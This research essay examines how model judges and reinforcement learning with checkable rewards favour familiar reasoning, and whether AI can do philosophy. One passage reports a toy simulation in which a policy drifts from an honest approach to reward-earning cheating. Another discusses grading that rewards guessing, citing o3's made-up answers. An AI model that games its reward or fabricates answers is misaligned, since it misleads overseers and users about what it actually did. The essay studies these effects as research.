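These results come from two families of small models tested on very short fiction, and current judges are often far more capable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from a very small Qwen3 model but 12–15% of those from stronger MiniMax models. On Zhou, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, adding an irrelevant feature such as confident wording or a false citation overturned 35% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts and 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

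A strong judge might therefore favour familiar text less, but neither study measured that. High accuracy on ordinary comparisons also doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore irrelevant features. Two reward models were both about 83% accurate on the same benchmark, but adding the irrelevant features overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

The stage-by-stage test also leaves out one source of bias, because each judge read only the other model family's stories. Awuni and colleagues measured a bias towards text from related models. If a developer uses a judge from the same family as the writing model, that bias could still favour the family's usual style, even if training never changed the judge's general preferences.

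### Unusual but correct arguments

No published study appears to have tested whether model judges mark down correct arguments for being unconventional. The closest work is on grading mathematical proofs, where a judge often has a reference solution and a list of steps that earn marks. A proof that uses a different method may contain none of those steps.

Developers know about this problem. The grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) tell the judge to match the steps of a different but valid method to steps with the same logical role, and to give equivalent marks. A prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge that the reference solution isn't necessarily the only valid one. *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter about unfinished work and gives no credit for an incomplete alternative to a main step, even if its core insight is correct. These instructions don't show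 how fairly the judges apply them.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives one example of a judge being too harsh. A solution used a valid approach with coordinates but mislabelled a point, and the judge treated everything after that as unjustified. The judge might have done the same with a standard proof, so the example isn't evidence of a bias against unusual methods.

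Removing the reference solution and marking scheme would stop the judge from comparing every proof with the standard one, but it can also make the judge miss errors. On one problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a judge given this material found a serious flaw in a proof and gave it 1 mark out of 7. Without the material, the judge rated the same proof essentially correct and gave it 7.

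The same matched pairs of common and rare arguments could test both human raters and model judges. Mathematics would be a good place to start, because a computer proof checker could confirm that a standard proof and an unusual one are both correct, whereas no such checker exists for arguments about copied minds.

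## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program to compare the model's final answer with the known solution. Familiar wording doesn't raise the score, so this training avoids the biases of human raters and model judges. It still favours common approaches, because the program can only reward what the model writes, and the model writes common approaches more often.

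### One group of attempts

GRPO makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how far its mark is above or below the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. A group usually has 8 or 16 attempts. The standard version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's marks, which helps rare successes. If only one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9, roughly 15 times the 0.26 that each passing attempt gets when 15 pass.

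But if all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems are the most likely to produce such groups, so the model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn. (A group in which every attempt passes also has no effect, but there is little left to learn from it.)

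If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

This chance is about 81% when p is one in ten, and about 1.6% when p is one in a thousand. In the second case, it would take about 63 groups on average to get one that contained a success. Groups of 256 would raise the chance to 23%, but each would take 16 times as much compute.

The same arithmetic applies to two approaches to a single problem. If a common approach produces a correct answer in one attempt out of ten and a rare one in one out of a thousand, training will reward the common approach in most groups, and very few groups will contain the rare one.

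The mark also comes only at the end of an attempt, so it doesn't identify the step that earned it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this sparsity the root cause of the difficulty of assigning credit. Training reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the decisive idea. Over many groups of attempts, this mostly cancels out because the same detour also appears in failed attempts, but a rare idea may not appear often enough for the averaging to work.

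### How an early lead grows

In July 2026, Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, posted a toy model of this process. A policy chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. As in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, the push on each action is its probability times its advantage, so the more likely of the two good actions keeps increasing its lead in probability over the other.

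The same equations show how large the effect can be. Suppose a model uses a common approach on 10% of attempts and a rare one on 0.1%, and both always work while everything else fails. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, the common approach has gone from 100 times as likely as the rare one to about 2,900 times as likely, and the rare approach has dropped from one attempt in 1,000 to about one in 3,000.

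Luck also matters, because real training works from samples. When Geodesic started the two good actions at equal probabilities, simulated runs ended with very different mixtures, depending on which action came up in the first few steps. Small batches and large updates widened the spread.

A head start can outweigh a higher reward for a while. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest approach solves 80% of tasks and a form of cheating always earns full reward. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy first learns the honest approach and switches to cheating only if training continues long enough. Geodesic stresses that these simulations suggest what to look for in language models and don't prove that the same thing happens there.

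Some forms of update don't increase the lead. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as multiplying each strategy's probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ is the amount of training. Two strategies with the same f therefore keep their original ratio of probabilities. A strategy with a lower f loses ground to one with a higher f, even if some problems can be solved only by the first.

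If 70% of a set of geometry problems need classical constructions and 30% need coordinates, a model that tries constructions on 60% of its attempts and coordinates on the rest solves 54% of the problems on the first attempt. If training raises the share of constructions to 90%, first-attempt success rises to 66%. But with ten attempts at each problem, the share solved falls from 99.8% to 89.5%, because the model now rarely tries coordinates. Liu proves that when each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in average first-attempt success makes the model worse at at least one problem.

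That proof assumes that the model mixes its strategies in the same proportions whatever the problem. A real model's choice can depend on the problem, and *Select and Improve* describes a model that learned to choose this way. The researchers taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forward through the steps or backward from the result. Working forward suits puzzles that ask for the result, and working backward suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. After supervised fine-tuning on both methods, the model picked one at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on longer puzzles of both kinds rose above 95%.

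Models trained on only one of the methods levelled off at about 50–60%, and the researchers saw no new method emerge. A less common strategy can therefore persist through this training if the model has already learned it and can identify the problems that need it.

Variety in the training problems may help rare patterns too. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model in which a general habit of reasoning, such as thinking about how to earn reward, competes with tricks specific to one kind of task. The habit starts out rare, but practice on one kind of task also strengthens it on others, so with enough kinds of task it wins. The rarer it is at the start, the more kinds are needed. This result depends on the habit giving better results on average and carrying over at least as well as the tricks do. If both conditions hold, starting out rare is less of a handicap for a widely useful pattern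 than for one that helps with only a few problems.

### Does this training create reasoning or select it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They mostly test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If the trained model beats its base model at k = 1 but not at k = 256, training has probably made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

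Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models on mathematics, code and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On problems from AIME, the American school mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

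The gap also grew as training went on. In one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Adding a weak KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the penalty might have been expected to preserve the base model's range. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning scored higher than the base model at every k.

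A base model may get some of these results by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, five out of six such problems did. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky guesses don't explain most of the base models' success.

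Changes in pass@k also show only the net effect of problems gained and lost. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total hid the gains. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average still fails all 256 about 60% of the time.

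Most of the damage came late in training. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average first-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By then, training was mainly on problems the model already solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to training that erased rare correct solutions the base model had.

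Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their method can learn from these groups because it gives each failure a mark of −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average. Training therefore makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. The lack of signal from all-failed groups comes from the standard method, not from using checkable answers.

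### Finishing on time and formatting the answer

Much of the first-attempt gain may have little to do with finding solutions. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models that they had started from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is reaching an answer before the limit on tokens runs out.
- Reliability is being right more often among the answers that the model finishes.
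- Reach is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

Under tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. The starting models often had a workable approach but ran out of tokens. On the problems where training helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% when Yang allowed them 64,000 tokens. The trained models reached 68% at the 4,000-token limit. When the starting models had enough tokens, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

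Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and further sampling or a reading of the solution ruled out all but about five. But most of the starting models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

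Training with a marking program also rewards presenting answers in a form the program can find. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal activity of a small Qwen model during training on mathematics. Training mainly strengthened features tied to layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols that mark off a formula. When the researchers artificially added those features to the model without this training, they recovered around 80% of the gain. In one test, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%.

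That test counted an answer only if the model put it in the required wrapper. When the researchers ignored the wrapper, training changed accuracy much less, so the model had often reached the right answer before training but had not put it in a form the program accepted. Much longer training did raise accuracy regardless of format, from 30% to 41%. Du and colleagues also took 29 problems that another Qwen model had solved only after training, and found that its untrained version solved all of them within 64 attempts.

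The same pattern appears when no reasoning is involved. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made facts much easier to draw out of models, but that the gap between models with and without this training narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

### When training does add something

The best evidence against pure selection comes from tasks that the starting model almost never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots. The team invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in training. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts.

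Ordinary training, which rewarded only complete solutions, failed as expected because the model never produced one. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved at first but soon stopped, and it still wrote almost no fully correct programs. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and ended at nearly 100%.

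The skills carried over less well to problems that needed a new idea. In a separate test on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately. They did worst when the solution required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a starting position makes the motion repeat exactly.

*AuXSpec* (2026) gives a less artificial example, in which a model turns descriptions of programs into formal specifications. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the earlier version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one did not, and missed 1 that the earlier one solved. Unlike the base models that Yue and colleagues studied, the earlier version did not catch up, but it had already been fine-tuned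 and may have lost some variety as a result.

Prolonged training on its own has a weaker record. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer than usual and reported progress on puzzles where the base model did poorly. Yang's study included a later version of that model. On physics problems, all of its gain at its own token limit came from finishing within that limit more often, even though its training had included science problems. Both findings can be true, since a model may learn to solve new puzzles but only learn to finish sooner on other problems.

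Reinforcement learning may achieve more with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 from its starting level by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models presumably learned new patterns from the teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning then taught them to use those patterns reliably.

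### How much prior exposure is enough?

All of these experiments except the one with the invented game used models whose training text is too large to search for every relevant skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. They also counted an answer as correct only if every step of the reasoning was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not count.

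The base models learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base models occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Training on problems far beyond the models' range gave little or no benefit. Yue and colleagues may therefore have found no new ability because they tested familiar kinds of problem, on which the base models had little left to learn.

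A second experiment varied how often a particular setting appeared in the base model's training text. The same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Nearly all of the first-stage training text used one setting, and the other appeared only in problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, in problems with up to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the rare setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the first-stage text. At 1%, the skills transferred well, even to the longest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model needed only simple examples of the rare setting because it could learn the complicated reasoning elsewhere.

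The 1% figure can't be assumed to apply to real models. The threshold could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%, and the models tested had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic problems. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 1% would be 59 billion tokens, far more than exists on most specialist subjects, but large models can borrow skills from related subjects. It still seems likely that reinforcement learning generally needs some relevant material in the earlier training to build on.

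Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring how often the model already produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step separately before training begins. If it does both, reinforcement learning can make complete solutions more frequent. If it can perform the steps but almost never combines them, it needs help combining them. If it can't perform the steps, it first needs to learn them from examples.

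In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably perform every step could still fail to improve if no complete solution ever came up during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps then made large gains possible. This matters for unusual reasoning, which often consists of ordinary steps in a rare order. For example, each step in the argument about voting copies that starts from the purpose of a vote is familiar from other debates.

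### A few hundred borrowed tokens

In an October 2026 experiment reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues identified where in the text of individual answers the gain occurred. They used a 4-billion-parameter base model and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. The training raised first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but it raised accuracy to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

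The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Later tokens mattered more, but the researchers couldn't reproduce their effect with simple rules. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers at fixed kinds of places made it much less accurate. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

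These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so borrowing at four per cent of positions still put roughly 250 borrowed tokens in each. Every borrowed token also affected what the base model wrote next, and the answers grew to nearly twice the base model's usual length.

The mixture also solved more problems than either model when it had many attempts:

| Percentage of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
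|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

(These figures come from a separate, larger run. The mixture's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be chance.)

The trained model had evidently learned to make useful choices, but this did not show up in its own pass@256 score because its answers had also become less varied. It seems possible to get much of the accuracy without losing as much variety. The method is a way to study training, but it runs both models at every step, which takes too much computation for ordinary use.

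Small changes at many points can also blur the distinction between selection and creation. Suppose a proof depends on 30 choices, and the base model makes each of them correctly half the time. It would get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for an experiment to observe. If training raises the chance of making each choice correctly to 95%, the model writes the proof about 21% of the time. Training selected choices that were already common in the base model, but together they produce a proof that the base model would practically never have written.

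### The mathematics of 2026

Claims that language models can only repeat what they have read are hard to reconcile with the mathematics of the past year:

- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
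- By July, a counterexample from work with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is a non-zero constant.
- In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.
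- In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.
- In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. The paper gives an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

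None of these conclusions was an established result in the models' training text. Two of them contradict a famous conjecture, and a model that simply favoured the most familiar claim would presumably have kept trying to prove the conjecture.

The models could still have reached new conclusions by familiar methods. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarks that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, one only has to compute the determinant and show that two different points go to the same place. There are far too many possible polynomials to try blindly, so something probably guided the search towards promising ones. Tao's remark leaves open whether that guidance came from a new combination of known constructions or from an idea that nobody had used before.

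Verifying a proof establishes that its conclusion is true but doesn't show how original its method is. Mathematicians get most of their results by combining known techniques, so a proof that does the same would hardly count as mere repetition. The results also can't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because the models behind several of them are unreleased. Outsiders therefore can't give the corresponding base models thousands of attempts at the same problems, and can't separate the effect of training from the effects of model size or a long search.

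Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Its failure on the others would be evidence that it still depends on common patterns if those problems needed less familiar techniques and were otherwise no harder, but not if they were simply harder.

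These successes do show that a model can reach very unfamiliar conclusions when something can check them. The Xena Project (2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. A checker accepts a strange proof as readily as a conventional one, so developers can reward strange but correct proofs in training, or have a model make many attempts and discard the failures themselves. Checking by eye is less dependable. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*).

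### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they describe solving them as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and argue that the companies' push to solve them harms mathematics.

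Their distinction closely fits the reward used in this kind of training. If a program checks only whether a proof is correct, a proof that makes clear why a theorem is true gets the same reward as one that nobody can follow. A method that would help with many other problems likewise gets the same reward as a trick that works once. Developers could also reward clear or reusable ideas, but a person or a model would have to judge which ideas qualify, and that would bring back the preference for familiar text that the checker had removed.

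An opaque proof can still lead to understanding if people study it afterwards. Tao attempts this in his post on the Jacobian counterexample, an answer already known to be correct. But this work takes time, and a company that measures progress by how many famous problems it solves has little reason to wait for it.

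## Reasoning that is hard to check

Much reasoning is hard to check, meaning that no program can verify its quality and competent people often disagree about it. Philosophy is the clearest case. Other cases are research that clarifies concepts (such as what should count as manipulation), strategy spanning decades, and deciding to reject a question as badly posed.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes conceptual questions as having no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, although people can make progress by debating arguments. Many subjects mix these questions with checkable ones. For example, a program can verify a proof that several requirements for a voting system contradict one another, but not whether those requirements capture what people mean by fairness.

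### Why the reward is weak

A program can compare a number with the known solution almost instantly. When no program can check the reasoning, the reward has to come from people or model judges, and the more they disagree, the more ratings are needed. Suppose 75% of qualified raters prefer the better of two arguments. About 16 ratings would put the majority two standard errors away from an even split. If only 55% prefer it, that takes about 400 ratings. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short argument, so 400 ratings would take 33 to 100 hours.

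Collecting more ratings also only establishes what most raters think. If 400 ratings split 55% to 45% and the minority has a considered objection, the ratings don't settle who is right. A developer who drops the items that divide raters removes the question from training.

Feedback on long-range strategy comes late and is weak evidence of whether the strategy was sound. Suppose a sound twenty-year plan succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. If someone initially thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or poor, seeing it succeed after twenty years raises the probability that it was sound from 50% to only about 55%.

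Replies that reject the question are hard to check for a different reason. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (August 2026) gives the example "why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?" He didn't, and a good reply would say so. But a program that compares replies with a stored answer can reward that reply only if the person who wrote the problem expected the question to be rejected.

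The question about the voting copies may be badly posed too. "One person, one vote" assumes we can count persons, and it isn't clear whether a program running twice is one person or two. A reply that rejects the question for this reason might be the best one available, but a rater who wanted a yes or no could easily mistake it for the platitude that copies raise deep issues of identity.

Marking schemes can also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so a guess never does worse than an honest refusal. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, the expected score is

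p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. This fix works for names and dates, where someone knows which answers are wrong, but not for a disputed question in ethics.

The essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. These figures fit the incentive to guess, but the two models differ in many ways, and both are now old. The questions also had known answers. The philosophical equivalent would be to measure whether this training makes a model more inclined to treat unsettled questions as settled, and the essay's author knows of no such measurement.

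### Will AI be worse at philosophy than at other work?

Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, has warned for several years that AI could be "differentially bad" at philosophy and long-range strategy. Training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and Dai argues that these fields have neither. People also lack a good account of how philosophy makes progress, so they can't write down what a model should do. Dai's greater worry is that AI could set philosophy back if models become better at persuading people of bad ideas than at finding good ones.

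In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had the wrong number of fingers. Clear pictures of hands were a small part of the training data, as good philosophy is. Developers can photograph more hands, and anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, but philosophy has no similar way to get more good examples or spot errors. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands, as one would expect from the comparison.

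Scarce data may be the weaker part of this argument, because models can transfer skills from common subjects to rare ones. The quality of the data seems a more serious problem. Dai points out that a lot of unhelpful text is also called philosophy, and a model that predicts all of it well has learned to write average philosophy.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is more hopeful about training. He describes much of philosophy as extending concepts beyond familiar cases. For instance, a philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief, then test the definition on odd cases where someone's justified belief is true only by luck. On this view, philosophy is how people deal with questions unlike those they learned from, and advanced AIs will face such questions constantly.

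His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people are much less sure whether emotional rhetoric is. An AI that could predict how a listener would respond to every possible wording would face choices that no human speaker has faced. It couldn't always ask for guidance, because the way it phrased the question might determine the answer.

Carlsmith separates being able to do this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects AIs to gain the ability eventually as they become more capable, and thinks the disposition is the harder part. He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as honesty, only ways that people would endorse on reflection.

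He accepts that philosophy may be harder to train for than other conceptual work. Developers who want a model to reason well about the future can at least grade its short-term forecasts, but philosophy never gets feedback of this kind. Still, he thinks developers can make progress with examples from the best human philosophers, expert evaluation, and AI that helps experts judge work beyond their own level.

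In a reply to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai doubts that slow and expensive human feedback will be enough. Philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, which means examples of human philosophy must include many errors. Developers would seemingly have to either impose one tradition on everyone or have the AI reproduce the whole mixture, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

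Bad philosophy is harder to notice than bad mathematics. Mathematical mistakes show up when a proof fails or a number comes out wrong, but recognising bad philosophy takes good philosophical judgement, and a persuasive enough argument could mislead even someone who has it. Some people nonetheless think philosophy needs no special treatment. One commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argued that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy, just as they would with mathematics, and wouldn't willingly hand power to it.

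The same commenter also argued that the problem of answers that look good but are bad isn't specific to philosophy. An AI could equally propose bad economic policies that look good, so the commenter thought researchers should work on rewarding honest and competent answers in every field. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policy but might permanently lock in mistaken values. That is a reason to care more about philosophy, but it doesn't show that the problem is a different one. The commenter seems right that the mechanism is general, since any reward based on appearances can favour bad answers that look good. But such answers are less likely to be corrected by other evidence in philosophy than in other fields.

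*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers another reason for optimism. Williamson, a philosopher and logician, holds that philosophy is much less different from the sciences than most people believe. If he is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. (The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but wanted the opposing view to circulate.)

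Philosophy also has one practical advantage, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Dai acknowledges this, as does the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). But working faster helps only if the reasoning improves as it goes on.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Training on expert judgements can make a model better than the experts only if they can recognise work better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

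*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less confident. It suggests that checking work on the hardest conceptual tasks might not be much easier than doing it. Dai likewise notes that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem can reach very different conclusions. AIs could also produce more arguments than people have time to read, and Dai expects many people would then be tempted to let the AIs decide.

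Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of checking. Suppose a model argues that the copies should share one vote, because votes pool independent judgements and the copies' judgements aren't independent. Someone objects that the copies will have different experiences and may soon disagree. A rater can tell fairly quickly that this objection is relevant. But to approve the original argument, the rater must be satisfied that no serious objection exists, which can take as much thought as writing a paper on the subject. So it should be easier to reward a model for finding real flaws than for being right.

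The Parfit example also benefits from hindsight, because other philosophers have spent decades examining his arguments. A rater who sees an unsigned argument for the first time has no such help, and may struggle to tell a strange argument that is right from one that is confused.

Cooper and colleagues take an intermediate position. They think people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion, especially when they can see what the argument responds to. For example, an objection to utilitarianism based on infinite populations has little force against someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite ones, whatever one thinks of utilitarianism itself.

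Their ratings lend this some support. In one published example, four people scored a critique of approval voting at 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the raters were a small group using a detailed scoring guide, and one person rated 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques. Philosophers from other traditions might agree with them less.

### How well do models judge and produce arguments?

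The same dataset tests models as judges of philosophy. Each critique in it attacks one of 442 short positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques.

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is often made to arguments of this type, but it fails here because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, that all her beliefs, including the moral ones, are true.

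The three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and labelled the argument as a well-known fallacy. This was one of the model's largest mistakes. It resembles giving the usual answer to an altered riddle, because the model recognised a type of argument and applied the stock objection.

Cooper and colleagues scored the judges on pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's loss was zero if it ranked a pair in the same order as their main rater. Otherwise, its loss was the difference between the rater's two scores, so reversing a clear verdict counted more than reversing a close one. Random scores gave an average loss of 0.173, compared with 0.158 for GPT-3.5, 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5. Newer and larger models were generally better, so progress in judging arguments has followed general progress fairly well.

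However, reasoning at length made little difference. The table gives the average loss for the same model with reasoning off and on (lower is better).

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

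All of these differences are within the margins of error of about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. That is plausible, but the models wrote out a step-by-step analysis even with reasoning off, as Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia. Cooper and colleagues were therefore comparing two kinds of reasoning, and one would expect a smaller difference than between reasoning and none.

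The scores may also overstate how well the models judge critiques. Most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising who wrote each critique. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is no longer current.

*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tests whether models can produce philosophy as well as judge it. A model proposes a definition of a concept, then repeatedly looks for a counterexample and repairs the definition. Philosophers have improved their definitions this way since Plato, but the models' definitions grew longer and less natural and kept returning to the same sub-concepts. The comparison is demanding because it sets one model's repeated attempts against the work of a whole profession over long periods.

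Some questions in philosophy are easier to mark because they ask what a theory implies, not whether it is true. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models understand legal philosophies and can apply them in legal reasoning. A high score would be good evidence of understanding, but it wouldn't show that a model can decide between the theories.

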